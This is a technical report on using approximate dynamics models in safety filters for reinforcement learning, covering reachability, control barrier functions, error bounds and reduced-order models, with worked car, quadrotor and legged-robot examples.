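# Using approximate dynamics models to classify states as safe or unsafe in reinforcement learning

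## Safe states, unsafe states and the models used to tell them apart

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a controller by trial and error. At each time step an agent observes a state (for a robot, its position and speed, say), takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The rule that picks an action in each state is the agent's policy, and learning consists of changing that policy until it earns as much reward as possible over time. Write x for the state, u for the action, r for the reward and γ for a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

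r(x₀, u₀) + γ r(x₁, u₁) + γ² r(x₂, u₂) + …

Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn without a model of how their surroundings respond to actions. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the overlap of machine learning and control engineering, describes these "model-free" methods as extremely data-hungry and without any built-in safety guarantee. That is a serious drawback on a physical machine, because the agent may have to crash the machine to learn how to avoid crashes.

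A dynamics model gives the next state as a function of the current state and action, x′ = f(x, u), so the agent can predict where an action leads without carrying it out. The model may be a formula from physics, a table, or a neural network fitted to recorded data, and it is often the sum of a known part and a learned correction. Engineers can use it for the whole task, or only to judge whether a state or an action leads to failure, while a policy learns the task by other means. The models available for this judgement are usually rough. The subject of this report is how rough they can be before the judgement stops being useful.

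### Failed, doomed and merely unrecoverable by the backup

Suppose a car is driving at speed *v* straight at a wall a distance *d* away, and its brakes can slow it by at most *a* m/s². The failure set, meaning the states that count as failure in themselves, contains every state in which the car has reached the wall.

A car travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall 10 m away has not failed yet, but it can no longer avoid a collision. Under full braking at a m/s², a car moving at v m/s stops after v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it covers v²/(2a) metres. If that is more than its distance d from the wall, no policy can prevent the collision, and the car is in an unsafe state. With v = 20 m/s and a = 6 m/s², the boundary is at 400/12, or 33.3 m. The safe set consists of the states from which some policy can still avoid failure. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for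 Safety-Critical Systems*, work through the same case with a braking limit of 1, where the condition for safety reduces to v²/2 ≤ d. They use separate colours for collisions and for states where a collision is unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) says the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that breaks no rule now can still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable.

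A backup policy is a policy kept ready to avoid failure when the task policy's action is refused. Suppose the car's backup policy brakes gently, at 4 m/s², to spare the passengers. From 20 m/s it needs 50 m to stop. If the car is 40 m from the wall at that speed, it is still in the safe set because hard braking would save it, but the backup policy would drive it into the wall. A fixed backup policy therefore has its own, smaller safe set inside the full one. Engineers often settle for the smaller set because they can test whether a state belongs to it by simulating one policy from that state, whereas testing for the full set requires a search over every possible policy.

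Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) note in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* that some papers call a state safe if no failure has occurred yet, while others call it safe only if failure can still be avoided. Their own paper uses "safe" in the first sense and "viable" for the second. One of their examples is a robot that has stumbled past the point of recovery but has not yet hit the ground. This state is safe by their definition but unsafe in the sense used for the car. A reader comparing failure rates across papers has to check which definition each one uses.

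The safety value of a state is the smallest distance to failure along the best future the model predicts. For the approaching car, this is d − v²/(2a), which is 6.7 m when d = 40 m and −3.3 m when d = 30 m. The negative value means the car is 3.3 m short of the road it needs to stop. Safety classification is the decision whether a state, or the state an action leads to, is in the safe set, and the sign of the safety value determines the answer.

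Random disturbances complicate the definition, since a strong enough gust can make any policy fail. If the disturbances have a known limit, a designer can require safety in the worst case within it. Without such a limit, safety cannot be guaranteed for all future time, so Eisele and colleagues instead require that some policy keep the system out of failure for a fixed number of steps with probability at least 1 − δ, for a small δ. Much work in reinforcement learning uses a looser requirement that only limits the expected total of a safety cost. A policy can meet this requirement and still crash occasionally, so meeting it does not show whether a car in a particular state can stop.

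### How a safety filter uses the verdict

A safety filter is a component that sits between the task policy and the machine, checks each proposed action, and replaces or corrects those it classifies as unsafe. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare three designs built around a backup policy. The simplest to follow is model predictive shielding, which repeats this cycle several times a second:

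1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The model predicts the state that the action leads to by the next check.
3. From that predicted state, the model simulates the backup policy over a fixed horizon.
4. The filter tests whether the simulated path stays out of the failure set and ends somewhere the backup policy can hold the system indefinitely. For a car, that is a standstill short of the wall.
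5. If the path passes, the proposed action goes through unchanged. If it does not, the backup policy acts instead.

Suppose the car's backup policy is full braking and a filter checks the proposed action every 0.1 s. The car is 36 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and the task policy proposes to hold that speed. The model predicts that the car will be 34 m from the wall at the next check. Braking from there takes 33.3 m, so the filter accepts the action with 0.7 m to spare. At 34 m, the task policy again proposes to hold speed. The predicted distance is now 32 m, and the simulated car hits the wall even under full braking, so the filter rejects the action and brakes. The car stops in time because the previous check had already established that it could stop from 34 m. Each accepted action therefore leads to a state from which the backup policy can still avoid the wall, and this holds at every step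 as long as the car starts in a recoverable state and the model is right.

Other filters represent the safe set differently. Reachability analysis computes which states can, or must, reach a given set under the dynamics. To find the safe set, it works backwards from the failure set and marks every state from which failure cannot be avoided. This gives close to the largest possible safe set for the assumed dynamics. However, the usual method stores a value for every cell of a grid over the state space, and Schoellig and colleagues point out that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A control barrier function avoids the grid. The designer supplies a function that is non-negative on a safe set, and the filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that keeps the function from falling too fast. But finding a valid function for a complicated machine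 is hard. Both difficulties encourage engineers to use simpler models than the best they have.

A filter built on one backup policy also blocks actions unnecessarily, and a better model would not fix this. Kim and colleagues simulated a robot in a narrow hallway with a side pocket where it could hide, while an obstacle as wide as the hallway swept through at twice the robot's top speed. At each check, model predictive shielding tested only whether the robot could follow the task policy for 0.1 s and then retreat to the pocket. It left the task policy in charge 55.3% of the time, and the robot never reached its goal. A filter named gatekeeper also tested switching to the backup policy at later moments, up to 10 s ahead. It left the task policy in charge 87.5% of the time, and the robot reached its goal. These averages come from only five trials per method, but the mechanism is clear enough,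 since a retreat that is impossible now may become possible after the robot has moved further along. However, gatekeeper relies on up to 10 s of predicted driving on top of the 12 s retreat that every method simulated, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that predicted recoveries tend to become less accurate as they get longer.

### Ways for a model to be coarse

A coarse model is one that its users know to be inaccurate. The simplest inaccuracy is a wrong parameter. If the value of *a* comes from a dry test track and the road is wet, the equation has the right form but puts the boundary between safe and unsafe states in the wrong place.

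The model may also leave out variables. The car's model has no steering, so it classifies some states as unsafe even though the car could swerve past the wall. It also has no brake delay, so it can classify unsafe states as safe. At 20 m/s, a half-second delay adds 10 m of travel and moves the true boundary from 33.3 m to 43.3 m. Engineers leave variables out on purpose when they build a reduced-order model, which keeps only some of a system's variables, such as position and velocity. *Safety-critical control for autonomous systems* (2024) is a tutorial on designing safety functions from reduced-order models for flying, legged and wheeled robots, whose full dynamics have too many dimensions to handle directly.

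Coarse discretisation can mislabel states near the boundary between safe and unsafe. If grid cells are 5 m wide, the cell from 30 to 35 m contains both cars that can still avoid a crash at 20 m/s and cars that cannot, so either label is wrong for some of them. Coarse time steps can also cause missed collisions. If a simulation checks the car's position every half second, the car can move up to 10 m between checks, far enough to pass through a parked motorcycle without the simulation detecting a collision. Hobbs and colleagues consider sampled checks good enough for most practical purposes, and suggest a finer time step or an explicit error bound where they are not.

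A model learned from little data is harder to reason about, since its errors depend on where the data lie. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate this with a car on bumpy ground, fitting models of the ground's height to noisy measurements with a gap in the middle. A model whose built-in structure matched the regular bumps predicted the missing stretch well. A more flexible model, a Gaussian process, became less certain there, as it should. With the wrong structure or settings, though, both kinds of model could give biased and overconfident predictions. This matters for any filter that relies on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. One common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks on the same task and measure how much their predictions differ. Eisele and colleagues use this estimate to mark out the region where they trust the model's predictions, because learned models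 are typically unreliable outside their training data.

The last kind of coarseness comes from compression. A world model is a learned dynamics model that predicts a compressed state, called a latent, often from camera images. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how such models fail, points out that the latent may drop or blur the information that marks a hazard, and that an engineer cannot easily see whether it has. In the survey's example, a robot approaches an obstacle hidden behind something else. If the latent does not retain the obstacle's position, the model predicts a clear path. Better predictions from that latent would not help, because the position is no longer in it.

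### Two errors with different prices

A coarse model can cause two kinds of classification error. A false-safe error is when an unsafe state is classified as safe. For example, the filter lets the car reach 30 m at 20 m/s, where a crash is unavoidable. A false alarm is when a safe state is classified as unsafe, so the filter brakes unnecessarily at 45 m and the car loses a few seconds.

Accepting any number of false alarms to avoid one false-safe error makes sense only for machines that can stop without serious consequences. Hobbs and colleagues compare lift doors with aircraft. A lift door that reopens for nobody is a nuisance, but passengers can take the stairs, so its designers can accept many false alarms to make sure the door never misses a person. In an aircraft recovery system, an unneeded manoeuvre interrupts the mission, and a pilot who has experienced one may switch the system off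 and lose its protection. The hallway robot shows a similar problem, since it avoided the obstacle but never reached its destination.

The usual way to trade one error for the other is a margin, the amount by which the safety value must exceed zero before the filter accepts a state. With a margin of 5 m, the car in the example has to stay 38.3 m from the wall at 20 m/s. Schoellig and colleagues simulated a similar trade-off, using a planning controller and a speed limit instead of a filter and a wall. Their controller drove the car over the partly measured bumpy ground and kept its speed below the limit by a margin proportional to the model's estimated uncertainty. With no margin, the car broke the limit. With a margin of two standard deviations, it broke the limit less but performed its task worse. When they added measurements from the stretch that had been missing and kept the same margin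 rule, the car performed better and stayed within the limit. This was one toy problem, so it doesn't show how much performance a real robot would lose for a given gain in safety.

A fixed backup policy also leaves some margin for error, because the system can survive some mistakes about what that policy can do if a driver or second controller can do better. Suppose the filter relies on gentle braking at 4 m/s² and wrongly concludes that a car at 45 m can stop that way, when it needs 50 m. The car is still in the full safe set, so a driver or second controller that brakes hard will save it.

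### One model, three jobs

Checking actions is one of three uses for a dynamics model. Another is policy optimisation, which means improving a policy to raise its expected reward. In Dyna-style learning, the agent does this by training on experience that the model predicts, so it needs fewer real trials. The trained policy can then run without the model, but Wang and colleagues note that it may keep biases it learned from the predicted experience.

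The remaining use of the model is model-predictive control, or MPC. At every step, the controller uses the model to plan a short sequence of actions, carries out the first part, observes the result and plans again. Unlike in policy optimisation, the model is used for as long as the machine runs.

MPC and checking can involve almost the same computation. Schoellig and colleagues describe a predictive safety filter that solves the same kind of planning problem as MPC, with the same model and constraints. Only the objective differs. An MPC controller computes the plan that does the task best, while the filter computes a safe plan whose first action is as close as possible to the one the task policy proposed. So if checking does tolerate a worse model, the reason must lie in how its result is used, since its computation is no simpler.

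A safety filter can often tolerate a less accurate model than a task controller can. Suppose the car's task is to stop on a line 2 m from the wall as quickly as possible. To plan that, a controller needs the stopping distance to within a fraction of a metre. A filter only needs to know which side of the boundary the car is on, and most states are far enough from the boundary that a rough estimate is sufficient. At 100 m from the wall and 20 m/s, for example, the car is recoverable for any braking deceleration above 2 m/s². A filter can also treat uncertain states as unsafe, whereas an overcautious plan makes the car worse at its task. Hobbs and colleagues add that a safety mechanism is generally easier to verify than the controller it supervises, since the proof can ignore the task and need not be repeated when the task controller changes. The proof is easier, but they also state that a guarantee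 derived from a model is invalid when the real system departs from it significantly.

There are also reasons to doubt that safety checks tolerate model error well. A yes-or-no answer may rest on a long prediction, as it does for the hallway robot. A policy rewarded for speed will drive the car close to the boundary, where a small model error can change the answer. An MPC controller that slightly misjudges its approach to the line can correct itself at the next step, but a filter that has admitted an unsafe state cannot undo the mistake. Nor can an MPC controller that treats the wall as a constraint and misjudges the wall. Checking can also be harder than the task itself for a model that predicts reward, because the check may need a different kind of information. Wang and colleagues observe that such a model can fail to distinguish two histories that differ in the one variable that separates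 a safe action from a dangerous one.

Engineers commonly train a learned model to minimise its mean squared prediction error over the recorded data, and "accurate" usually means a low score on this measure. The score is unhelpful for checking safety because it doesn't show where the errors occur. Two models can have the same score although one has its errors at 100 m, where they don't change the verdict, and the other has them at 33 m, where they can. Whether checking needs a less accurate model than policy optimisation or MPC therefore depends on both how much error the check can tolerate overall and how small the error must stay near the boundary of the safe set. The cleanest experiment would use one model with known faults for all three purposes on the same task, and record both the failures and the reward.

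## What can be proved when the model's error is bounded

If engineers can bound a coarse model's error, they can calculate which states the model might misclassify. They can also set up the calculation so that every mistake is a false alarm. Both results start from an equation for the safety value.

### The safety equation

Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the failure set, with a minus sign inside the set. For dynamics f, the safety value V satisfies

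V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

The closest approach to failure is either the present distance or the closest approach still to come, whichever is smaller, assuming the best action at every step. A computer can solve the equation by repetition. It sets V₀ = l, which ignores the future, and then computes

Vₖ₊₁(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of Vₖ(f(x, u)) }

for every state on a grid, so that each round looks one time step further ahead. Take the car with brakes of 6 m/s², 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and time steps of 0.1 s. V₀ is 30 m. Under full braking the car would reach the wall after 2.28 s, so its value first turns negative in round 23. It settles at −3.3 m in round 34, when the braking car would have come to rest 3.3 m past the front of the wall. A calculation that stopped after 20 rounds would have classified this car as safe.

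Shih, Meier and Rai use this form in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*. In continuous time it becomes a partial differential equation, and the method is called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Shih and colleagues put the practical limit of exact computation at five state variables and mention a four-variable calculation that took three days.

For larger systems, researchers train a neural network to approximate V. Reinforcement learning algorithms can do this from sampled transitions, but the update above does not reliably shrink errors from one round to the next, which these algorithms need. As *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the usual remedy is a discount factor γ:

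V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the solution as a good approximation of the safety value, but not an exact one. A network trained this way can therefore misplace the boundary between safe and unsafe states even when the model is perfect.

### Turning every mistake into a false alarm

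Suppose a model f̂ predicts each next state to within ε. The real next state is then f̂(x, u) + e for some error e of size at most ε. Robust reachability assumes the most harmful such error at every step:

V̂(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over |e| ≤ ε of V̂(f̂(x, u) + e) }

This robust value never exceeds the true value. Both equal l before the first round. If the robust value is no higher than the true value after k rounds, the same holds after round k + 1, because the inner minimum is taken over a set that includes the real next state. A state with a positive robust value is therefore safe, and the only possible error is to classify a safe state as unsafe.

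Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) prove in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* that the error bound does not have to hold everywhere. A system that moves continuously can leave the region where V̂ is at least α only by crossing its surface, where V̂ equals α. If the bound holds on one such surface, with α zero or more, the policy that maximises the robust value keeps the system inside, however wrong the model is elsewhere. A digital controller acts at intervals, so the system can cross a thin surface between actions. In practice, the bound therefore has to hold in a layer about as thick as the distance the system moves in one step.

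Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, apply the same idea to a learned neural network model. They compare its predictions with held-out transitions to set an error interval for each state variable, then compute every state a given policy could reach if the errors stay within those intervals. If any of these states is in the failure set, the policy fails the check, and a second calculation works backwards from the failure set to find the starting states from which the policy is still safe. The check is only as reliable as the error intervals, which come from a finite set of transitions.

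### How far a model error can move the boundary

A designer can also compute V with the inaccurate model and classify a state as safe only if its value exceeds a margin that depends on ε and two other constants, L and K. If two states a distance δ apart receive the same action, they are at most Lδ apart one step later. K limits how fast l changes with the state, and it equals 1 when l is an ordinary distance.

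Start the real system and the model in the same state and apply the same actions to both. After one step they are at most ε apart. During the next step the dynamics stretch that gap to at most Lε, and the model adds a fresh error of up to ε. After T steps the gap is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹)

At each step the two distances to failure differ by at most K times the gap, so the closest approaches differ by no more than K times the largest gap. This holds for every sequence of actions, including the best one. The T-step safety value is therefore off by at most

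B = Kε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹)

If the estimated value of every state is within B of its true value, any state whose true value is further than B from zero gets the right label. Accepting only states with estimated values above B removes all false-safe errors, but it also rejects some safe states with true values up to 2B. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) also proves that if a value learned by a neural network is wrong by at most some amount, the network can wrongly accept only states whose true value is within that amount of the boundary.

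The size of the band depends mostly on L. Suppose the model's error is 1 cm per step, K is 1 and the check covers 50 steps. With L = 0.9 the band is 10 cm, and adding more steps won't push it past 10 cm, because the sum approaches 1/(1 − L). The band is 50 cm with L = 1 and 11.6 m with L = 1.1. L is below 1 when neighbouring paths get closer together, as in a heavily damped machine, and above 1 when they spread apart, as with a pole balanced on its end. If the filter simulates a single backup policy, L depends on how paths spread under that policy. A controller that steadies a drone can bring L below 1, even if the drone would tip over without it.

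The formula gives a worst-case bound, which is often much larger than the actual error. For the car, with steps of 0.1 s, L is about 1.05 because a difference in speed becomes a difference in distance. If the model's braking deceleration is wrong by 1 m/s², each step adds 0.1 m/s of error. Over 40 steps, the formula gives a bound of about 12 m on the error in the safety value. The actual error is 6.7 m when the model uses 5 m/s² and the true deceleration is 6 m/s².

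Discounting limits how sharply the safety value changes from state to state. Without it, the value can jump between neighbouring states. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) proves this limit for a discounted value that rewards reaching a target while avoiding failure. The proof requires γL < 1, where γ is the discount factor and L is the largest factor by which the distance between two states can grow in one step. But if L = 1.1, γ must be below 0.91, so an outcome 50 steps ahead counts for less than 1% of its original size, and a small fitting error can outweigh it.

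### One wrong number in the car's model

The car's real brakes deliver 6 m/s², so at 20 m/s the true boundary is 33.3 m from the wall. If the model assumes 8 m/s², its boundary is at 400/16 = 25 m, and the filter wrongly accepts every distance from 25 to 33.3 m. A task policy that holds its speed could bring the car to 25 m from the wall before the filter brakes, and the car would hit it at 10 m/s.

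If the model assumes 5 m/s², the boundary moves to 40 m, and the filter wrongly rejects distances from 33.3 to 40 m. The car loses some time but never hits the wall. Both models classify all other distances correctly, even though one overestimates the braking by a third.

The width of the misclassified band grows with the square of the speed. For the model that assumes 8 m/s², it is 2.1 m at 10 m/s and 18.8 m at 30 m/s. An engineer who knows only that the brakes deliver between 5 and 8 m/s² can assume 5, as in the robust equation. If the brakes actually deliver 8, the filter raises false alarms over 15 m of road at 20 m/s.

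### A margin built into a neural network

*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) builds the margin into the training of a network that approximates V. An earlier method, DeepReach, trains the network to satisfy the continuous-time safety equation and penalises deviations in both directions equally, so the network may overestimate safety as easily as underestimate it. ConDR instead trains the network to satisfy a shifted equation, whose exact solution never exceeds the true value and lies at most ετ below it, where ε is now the chosen margin and τ is the time horizon.

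This gap grows only in proportion to time, but it still depends on L. The margin covers errors in how fast the value changes, which depend on the model's error multiplied by the slope of V, and that slope can grow like Lᵀ.

The researchers tested the margin in a simulated chase between two aircraft, making the pursuer faster and the evader slower than the model assumed. For each margin, the collision rate stayed roughly level until the fractional speed error was about as large as the margin, then rose. With no margin, the network failed almost as quickly as DeepReach.

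With a correct model and a margin of 0.02, ConDR never collided from starting states that a grid calculation had confirmed as safe, while DeepReach collided from 4.6% of them. The two filters intervened about equally often. Raising the acceptance threshold of the older networks also eliminated collisions, but made them intervene 60–80% more than ConDR. When the same chase was described with six state variables instead of three, ConDR still collided from 2.1% of the safe starts, and from 7.8% against a stronger pursuer. The proof covers the exact solution of the shifted equation, which a trained network only approximates.

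### Where the error bound comes from

Every result so far assumes that the error bound ε is known. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) points out that a low average prediction error doesn't limit how far the machine can stray from the prediction, so it can't be used to establish ε.

Conformance testing checks a proposed error bound against recordings of the machine. An engineer takes the starting state and inputs from a recording, computes the set of outputs the model allows at each time step, and tests whether every measurement lies inside the corresponding set. This requirement, called reachset conformance, is weaker than requiring the model to reproduce each recorded path from start to finish, but it is enough to transfer a proof of avoiding a failure set from the model to the machine. If a measurement falls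 outside, the engineer can enlarge the error bounds until the predicted sets include it, while keeping those sets as small as possible.

In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) fitted error bounds to a model of a car brake. They recorded eight brake applications on a test bench, at different temperatures and with dry, wet and previously corroded surfaces. No single set of fitted parameters predicted all eight well. They then fitted the bounds to six of the recordings, and the resulting sets of predictions also enclosed the other two.

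Recordings can refute an error bound but never prove it, since the next one may fall outside the bound. In *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, Lützow and Althoff (2024) fitted bounds to 84 short recordings from an automated car and tested them on 304 others. The predicted sets contained 98.9% of the new measurements. Enlarging the fitted error sets by a factor of 1.2 raised this to 99.2%, and containing every measurement took a factor of 3, which they attribute to outliers in the data. If 1.1% of measurements fall outside the predicted sets, a filter that checks ten times a second would have a miss about once every nine seconds. Most misses would be harmless because the car is usually far from the boundary of the safe set, but the test doesn't show how many occur near it.

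Statistics can say how often a new recording should fit. If an engineer fits n parameters to m recordings, the expected probability that the model's sets contain a whole new recording is at least

1 − n/(m + 1)

The brake model had six fitted error widths and six recordings, so the formula gives a guarantee of only 14%. A 99% guarantee would take 599 recordings. Lützow and colleagues say that useful guarantees would need many more tests than theirs. The guarantee also holds only if new cases arise in the same way as the recorded ones. This condition fails whenever a reinforcement-learning agent's policy changes and takes the machine into situations that the old recordings do not cover.

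### Abrupt contact and bounds too large to use

Contact makes the margin formula almost useless. Suppose one robot's foot just clears a kerb, while another's, a millimetre lower, catches it. If their speeds differ by 0.5 m/s one step later, the Lipschitz constant L is at least 500, and the formula multiplies an error by about 250,000 over three steps. The real robot would trip only once, but the formula applies the worst-case growth at every step. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) notes that its own bound may also be weak if contacts make L high.

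The robust equation does not use L, so it remains correct if ε covers the error. But ε has to be large near a kerb. A model that places the kerb a millimetre too low may predict that the foot clears it, and then the whole change in speed is prediction error. Using such a large ε everywhere would shrink the safe set drastically. A bound that varies with the state, as in the work of Fisac and colleagues, could confine the large values to the area near the kerb. However, their proofs assume that the unknown part of the dynamics has a finite rate of change, which is not true of a sudden impact.

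Even without contact, an error bound can be too conservative to be useful. Suppose the car's model predicts a deceleration of 6 m/s² and the engineer allows for an error of 1 m/s² either way. The robust boundary at 20 m/s is then 40 m. It grows to 66.7 m with an allowance of 3 m/s² and to 200 m with 5 m/s². With 6 m/s², the worst-case car doesn't slow down at all, so the filter classifies every distance as unsafe. Fisac and colleagues warn that demanding very high confidence in the error bound can likewise leave an empty safe set, in which case the filter can never let the task policy act.

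Models that leave out variables need a separate argument, because their error depends on quantities that the model does not contain.

### Updating the bound while the machine runs

Fisac and colleagues start with a cautious error bound and tighten it as data arrive. They treat the gap between predicted and measured acceleration as an unknown function of the state and estimate it with a Gaussian process. This gives a best estimate and a standard deviation at each state, which they use to form a 95% interval. They then solve the robust equation with these intervals to get a new safe set. The 95% applies to each state separately, so the probability that the intervals are right everywhere on a surface is lower.

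They tested the method on quadrotors that learned to follow a changing target height in a room 2.8 m high. The safety model included only height, vertical speed, thrust and gravity, with an error allowance of ±1.5 m/s². An on-board controller kept the aircraft level. In the first test, the policy's weights all started at zero, so the quadrotor immediately fell. The filter took over near the floor and applied full thrust. After about a minute of repeated interventions, the policy roughly followed the target, and the quadrotor never crashed. The interventions slowed learning at first because the algorithm learned little while the filter was in control.

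In the second test, the method updated its bound after 10 s of flight. The new safe set was too large because the Gaussian process had too little data and its intervals were too narrow. A second check prevented a false-safe error by comparing each new measurement with the current bound and switching to the backup policy when confidence fell too low. After 20 s of data, the method computed a smaller safe set, and the quadrotor resumed its task without further interventions from this check.

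In the third test, the researchers switched on a fan near the floor during flight. The fan pushed the model's error beyond the allowance of ±2 m/s², which had easily covered it until then. The quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly without the second check, but with the check it moved away and stayed clear of the disturbed air. These were single demonstrations of vertical flight, so they don't give a failure rate. They do show that an update must allow for the possibility that a bound fitted to early data is wrong, or that an older bound no longer holds because conditions have changed.

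A bound may also need updating after engineers change the machine. On the brake test bench, Lützow and colleagues doubled a gain in the pressure controller, and for part of the next recording the measurements fell outside the predicted set. They widened the error bounds to cover the new recording without refitting the whole model. If no recordings exist after a change, they recommend widening the bounds by engineering judgement, which makes the predictions somewhat more cautious but carries no statistical guarantee.

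Shih and colleagues avoid the grid, so they can update safe sets for machines with more variables. They assume that the form of the dynamics is right but a parameter, such as the mass at the end of a robot arm, is uncertain. Before the task starts, they use reinforcement learning in simulation to train a backup policy that takes the parameter as an input. During the task, the filter simulates this policy from the current state for every parameter value that still seems plausible, and uses the lowest safety value. Each new measurement narrows the plausible range.

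This value provably never overstates safety over the simulated horizon if the plausible values form a discrete set that contains the true one. For a continuous range, the filter can only test samples, so the guarantee no longer holds.

In one simulation, a car with a true speed of 2.0 m/s had to pass an obstacle and reach a goal. A filter that assumed a speed of 1.8 m/s let the car hit the obstacle. With a filter that kept the initial range of 1.2 to 2.4 m/s, the car avoided the obstacle but missed the goal. When the filter updated the range, the car avoided the obstacle and reached the goal.

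Shih and colleagues also ran 200 trials for each of several simulated machines, under two levels of parameter uncertainty. Updating made little difference when trials started from random states. When they started close to an obstacle, with the larger uncertainty, updating raised the share of trials without a collision from 85% to 99.5% for a two-link arm, from 85% to 95% for a quadrotor, and from 27.5% to only 39.5% for a three-link arm. When the researchers added damping to the three-link arm's joints, its share rose to 87%, even though the model used a wrong damping value that they never corrected. They attribute the improvement to damping making a good backup policy easier to learn, so many of the undamped arm's collisions probably came from its policy rather than from model errors.

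## What can be proved when the model leaves out part of the system

A four-legged robot with 18 degrees of freedom has 36 state variables, but exact reachability calculations can handle only about five. Whether the robot walks into a wall depends only on its body's position, so engineers often protect complex robots with a model of position alone. They use this model to turn the task policy's request into a safe velocity command, and a tracking controller moves the legs, rotors or wheels to follow it. They treat any difference between the commanded and actual velocity as a disturbance acting on the simple model, much as robust reachability treats prediction errors.

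*Safety-Critical Controller Synthesis with Reduced-Order Models* (Cohen, Csomay-Shanklin et al., 2024) uses a quadrotor to show where a model that leaves out part of the system goes wrong. The model's equation, q̇ = v, is exact, because velocity v is the rate of change of position q. The error is assuming that the filter can choose v. A real quadrotor has to tilt before it can change its horizontal velocity, and the model leaves out tilt.

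### A speed limit that tightens near the obstacle

The filter has to keep a control barrier function h, which is positive inside a safe set and zero on its boundary, from falling too fast. At every state in the set, some available input must satisfy

ḣ ≥ −αh

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Under this condition h can lose at most a fixed fraction of its value per second, so it never turns negative. For the model q̇ = v, the condition becomes

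∇h(q) · v ≥ −αh(q)

where ∇h(q) is the gradient, which points in the direction in which h grows fastest. For the car approaching a wall, h is the distance d, and the condition is simply v ≤ αd.

The formula does not include the car's braking limit, so α must be small enough that the brakes can produce the required deceleration. A car that follows v = αd exactly decelerates at αv. At 20 m/s, α = 0.3 per second requires 6 m/s², the most the brakes can deliver, while α = 0.5 per second would require 10 m/s². With α = 0.3, the simpler model makes a car travelling at 20 m/s start slowing down 66.7 m from the wall, twice the 33.3 m it needs to stop.

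### When the tracking error dies away

*Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems* (Molnar, Cosner and colleagues, 2021) proves that safe velocity commands keep the full machine safe if the tracking error shrinks fast enough. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs via Reduced Order Models* (Molnar and Ames, 2023) extends the theorem to machines whose commands have limits, such as a top speed. Its filter simulates a backup policy on the simple model and applies the barrier condition at every point of the simulated path.

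Suppose the gap between the actual and the commanded velocity is at most A e^(−λt), so that it starts no larger than A and vanishes at rate λ. Let G be the most that h can change per unit change in the state. Then

ḣ ≥ −αh − GA e^(−λt)

and solving for the worst case gives

h(t) ≥ e^(−αt) [ h(0) − GA (1 − e^(−(λ−α)t)) / (λ − α) ]

The right-hand side never turns negative if λ > α and h(0) is at least GA/(λ − α). These conditions mean that the machine corrects its velocity faster than the filter lets it approach the boundary, and that it starts far enough from the boundary to allow for the initial error.

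For the car, G = 1. If it starts 1 m/s faster than commanded and α = 0.3, it needs 0.6 m of initial clearance when λ = 2 and 5 m when λ = 0.5. When λ is 0.3 or less, no finite clearance is enough for the proof. *Safety of layered control systems via control barrier morphisms* (2026) describes the common pattern in such proofs as two inequalities, one for a tracking error that decays and one for a barrier function that the error can lower. Subtracting a suitable multiple of the error from the barrier function gives a single barrier function for the full machine.

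It is easy to overestimate λ. Molnar, Cosner and colleagues simulated a robot whose controller accelerated it in proportion to its velocity error, with a gain of 1 per second. The robot avoided two obstacles when α was 0.1 or 0.2 and violated the safety limit when α was 0.5 or 1. A value of 0.5 looks acceptable beside a gain of 1, but the velocity command keeps falling as the robot approaches an obstacle, so the robot lags behind it. For a head-on approach with gain k, the distance obeys

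d̈ + kḋ + kαd = 0

and the solution oscillates through zero, which means a collision, whenever α is greater than k/4. With a gain of 1 the limit is 0.25, which agrees with the four simulations.

### When some error always remains

*Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (Compton, Cohen and Ames, 2024) objects that exponential tracking with no remaining error "never holds in practice". Wind, delays and changing commands all leave some error.

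Molnar and Ames had already proved a weaker result for this case. They assume that the squared velocity error settles at or below some value B, and add a term σ‖∇h‖² to the right-hand side of the barrier condition, which makes the filter more cautious. The machine may then enter the failure set, but h never falls below −B/(4σα). With their settings, σ = 0.1 m/s and α = 1 per second, a lasting error of 0.1 m/s would let the machine intrude by up to 2.5 cm. A designer can compensate by drawing the obstacle that much larger. But they could not prove that a permitted command always satisfies the stricter condition, so when none does, their software relaxes the condition at a heavy penalty.

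They tested this filter on a detailed simulation of the 36-variable quadruped, using a model with only position and heading. The robot got around the obstacle even though it had to keep walking at 0.1 to 0.2 m/s. Without the extra term, it came closer to violating the limit.

Compton and colleagues replace the fixed term with a correction c(x) that depends on the full state:

∇h · v ≥ −αh + c(x)

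For the car, this lowers the speed limit to αd − c. They prove that a large enough constant correction keeps the machine safe if the tracking error stays bounded and the tracking controller is fast enough. But a constant correction must be large enough for the worst moment, so it slows the machine more than necessary the rest of the time. Their predictive barrier function instead uses the smallest correction that works from the present state. To estimate it, the computer simulates the full machine and its tracking controller for a few seconds, finds the worst violation of the barrier condition, raises c in proportion and repeats.

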